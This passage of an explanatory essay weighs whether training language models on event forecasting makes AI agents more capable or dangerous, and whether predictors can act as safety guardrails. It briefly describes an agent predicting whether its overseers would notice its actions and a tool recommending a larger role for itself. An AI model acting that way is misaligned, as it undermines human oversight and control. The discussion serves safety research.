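The evidence for the four steps is uneven:

- **Training improves prediction.** Nearly every event-forecasting experiment supports this, though part of the gain may be simple recalibration.
- **Better prediction improves planning.** This is the weakest step for event forecasting. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, and co-training helped agents mainly by teaching them what their own actions do, which event questions don't teach.
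- **Better planning makes agents more capable.** This has good support when the predictions concern the agent's own options, as in the tests that compared simulators of different quality.
- **More capable agents may be more dangerous.** This depends on what the agent is trying to do and what it can access, which none of the forecasting experiments tested.

Branwen's objection to tool AI doesn't depend on the second step, because he expects people to turn tools into agents. His first argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed, so its owners will want to remove the human. Prediction markets already give traders this incentive. Alexander notes that a person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week. According to The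 Straits Times, Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi.

Branwen's second argument is that agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to read, what to learn from and how long to think. The Metal Ivy experiments fit this. When the model read summaries prepared in advance, its forecasts stopped improving at a level that depended on the length of the summaries. It improved much more once it could search and use other tools itself. But a forecaster that searches old news still can't affect the events it predicts unless somebody lets it place bets or run commands.

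Giving a predictor the power to act may take little work, as Bengio points out. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in April 2026, he explained that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about many actions produces a policy. For the slow online shop, a short program could ask about restarting the server, waiting, or waking the engineer, then carry out the best option, report the result to the predictor and ask again. The 2025 Scientist AI paper warns that users might build such an agent by accident. Bengio now plans to build one deliberately and expects to extend the safety guarantees to it, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

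This only works if the predictor can accurately predict the effects of the actions in question. A model that has learned from the news how often proposed laws pass would make a poor server agent, however many times the program asked it what to do.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum last edited in July 2024, argues that future goal-seeking agents could also become more dangerous by consulting forecasters that other people had built. Raising forecasters to human level would help those agents more than it helps people, who already have human-level judgment. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the available tools are still weak. Capable agents have since arrived, often built on the same language models as the forecasters, so this proposal is out of date. Agents' access to forecasters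 is still a concern, because an agent with $8 can buy a forecast without being trained to make one. That would help an agent that trades or lobbies much more than one that repairs servers.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend giving itself a larger role, because it may be the most effective resource available. A forecaster that only gives probabilities can't propose this, but if someone asks whether a project is more likely to succeed under a committee or under the AI, an accurate answer may favour the AI.

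### Laboratories have more direct methods

The main reply is that companies that want better agents can train them on the results of their own actions, as the Qwen team and others have done. Those results arrive within minutes, whereas a question about an election may take months to resolve and concerns something the agent can't affect. If laboratories already have the better method, public work on event forecasting adds little to the danger.

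The Metal Ivy post claims that a few thousand dollars of forecasting training improves a model's forecasts more than two years of general progress did, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The writer infers that the large laboratories aren't training on forecasting yet. They may have judged that it wouldn't help their products, including agents, or they may have overlooked a cheap improvement, in which case publishing the method could matter. Wiblin similarly asked why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it would be more capable. Bengio answered that fierce competition keeps them focused on small changes to their current methods. The Metal Ivy comparison can't settle which explanation is right, since it comes from one developer and 100 past questions.

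The reply is also weaker in areas where agents can't practise quickly. A laboratory can reset a broken server repeatedly, but it can't rerun an election, a lobbying campaign or a merger. Event questions may be the easiest way to give a model practice at predicting people and institutions in these areas, and an agent with harmful aims would find that skill useful. Although such practice wouldn't teach the agent how people respond to its own actions, it gives more reason for caution than the server example suggests.

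### Foresight as a safeguard

Better foresight can also prevent harm. Before deleting a folder, an agent could estimate how likely it is to contain a shop's only copy of its orders. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this kind of check using a separate predictor. When an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and the system compares those forecasts with safety thresholds before allowing the patch.

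In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, the system compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the action when the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose the chance of losing the orders is 0.1% if the agent leaves the folder alone and 1% if it deletes it. Deleting the folder raises the odds about tenfold, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. A threshold of 1 allows the odds to rise by a factor of at most 2.7, so the system blocks the deletion.

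The same rule could allow a more harmful action when the risk is already high. When a disk is dying, the chance of losing the orders might be 30% if the agent waits and 40% if it restarts the server. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.67, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.44, so the system allows the restart. But the restart adds 10 percentage points of risk, whereas the deletion would have added 0.9. A designer would probably want to limit the added risk as well as the ratio.

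Both of these are designs, with no measured case of a forecast stopping an agent from taking an irreversible step. The closest measurements, from the RWML and BAGEN experiments, concern wasted effort rather than harmful actions. Preventing disasters may be harder because it depends on accurate forecasts of rare events, which training with the Brier score does little to improve.

An agent's ability to predict the effects of its own actions mainly protects against accidents. An agent with harmful aims could use the same ability to predict whether its overseers would notice. A separate predictor avoids this problem, but Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal requires the predictor to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Guarding a very capable agent therefore means building a predictor that somebody could turn into another very capable agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical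 measures can't remove this risk and also call for laws and international treaties.

### Which forecasting work lies nearest to agency

The kinds of forecasting differ in how much they could teach an agent:

| Kind of question | Example | What practice could teach an agent |
|---|---|---|
| An event, with no condition | Will the provider's network fail tonight? | Calibration, and searching if the model does its own research |
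| An event, given someone else's choice | Will the economy shrink if the opposition wins? | How people and institutions tend to behave, though not reliably what causes what |
| The effect of a stated action | Will the shop go down if the agent restarts the server? | The predictions that planning requires |
| The agent's own performance | Will the agent finish the repair by eight? | Which tasks to accept and when to ask for help |

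The last two kinds of prediction are the closest to agency, but they are also the most useful for safety. A guardrail has to predict the effects of actions, and an agent that can predict its own failure can alert the engineer when it needs help.

Forecasting companies have their own reason to work on questions about the effects of actions, because customers want help with decisions. The Metal Ivy model's last rounds of training included questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?", and FutureSearch sells forecasts of what will follow from a customer's choice. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can also write their own questions about the future. Deciding which questions to ask is similar to deciding which plans to consider, and accurate probabilities alone don't improve that part of planning.

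Bengio and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that a predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without being an agent, as long as its training doesn't reward those effects, so they would not rank the risks by kind of question. Branwen sees no firm boundary between tools and agents. Google Maps, for example, only recommends routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. On that view, hard enough training on any kind of question could be a problem.

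The two sides partly disagree about which danger matters. Bengio and colleagues' proof concerns whether a predictor will develop its own goals, while the planning-overhang argument concerns what other agents could do with a predictor that has no goals. The second danger depends more on who can use the predictor and what they can ask. A developer could make a forecaster less useful to agents by training it only on outside events, supplying articles instead of letting it search, and refusing questions about the effects of commands. But that forecaster couldn't check an agent's actions, which is the first use Bengio plans for his predictor.
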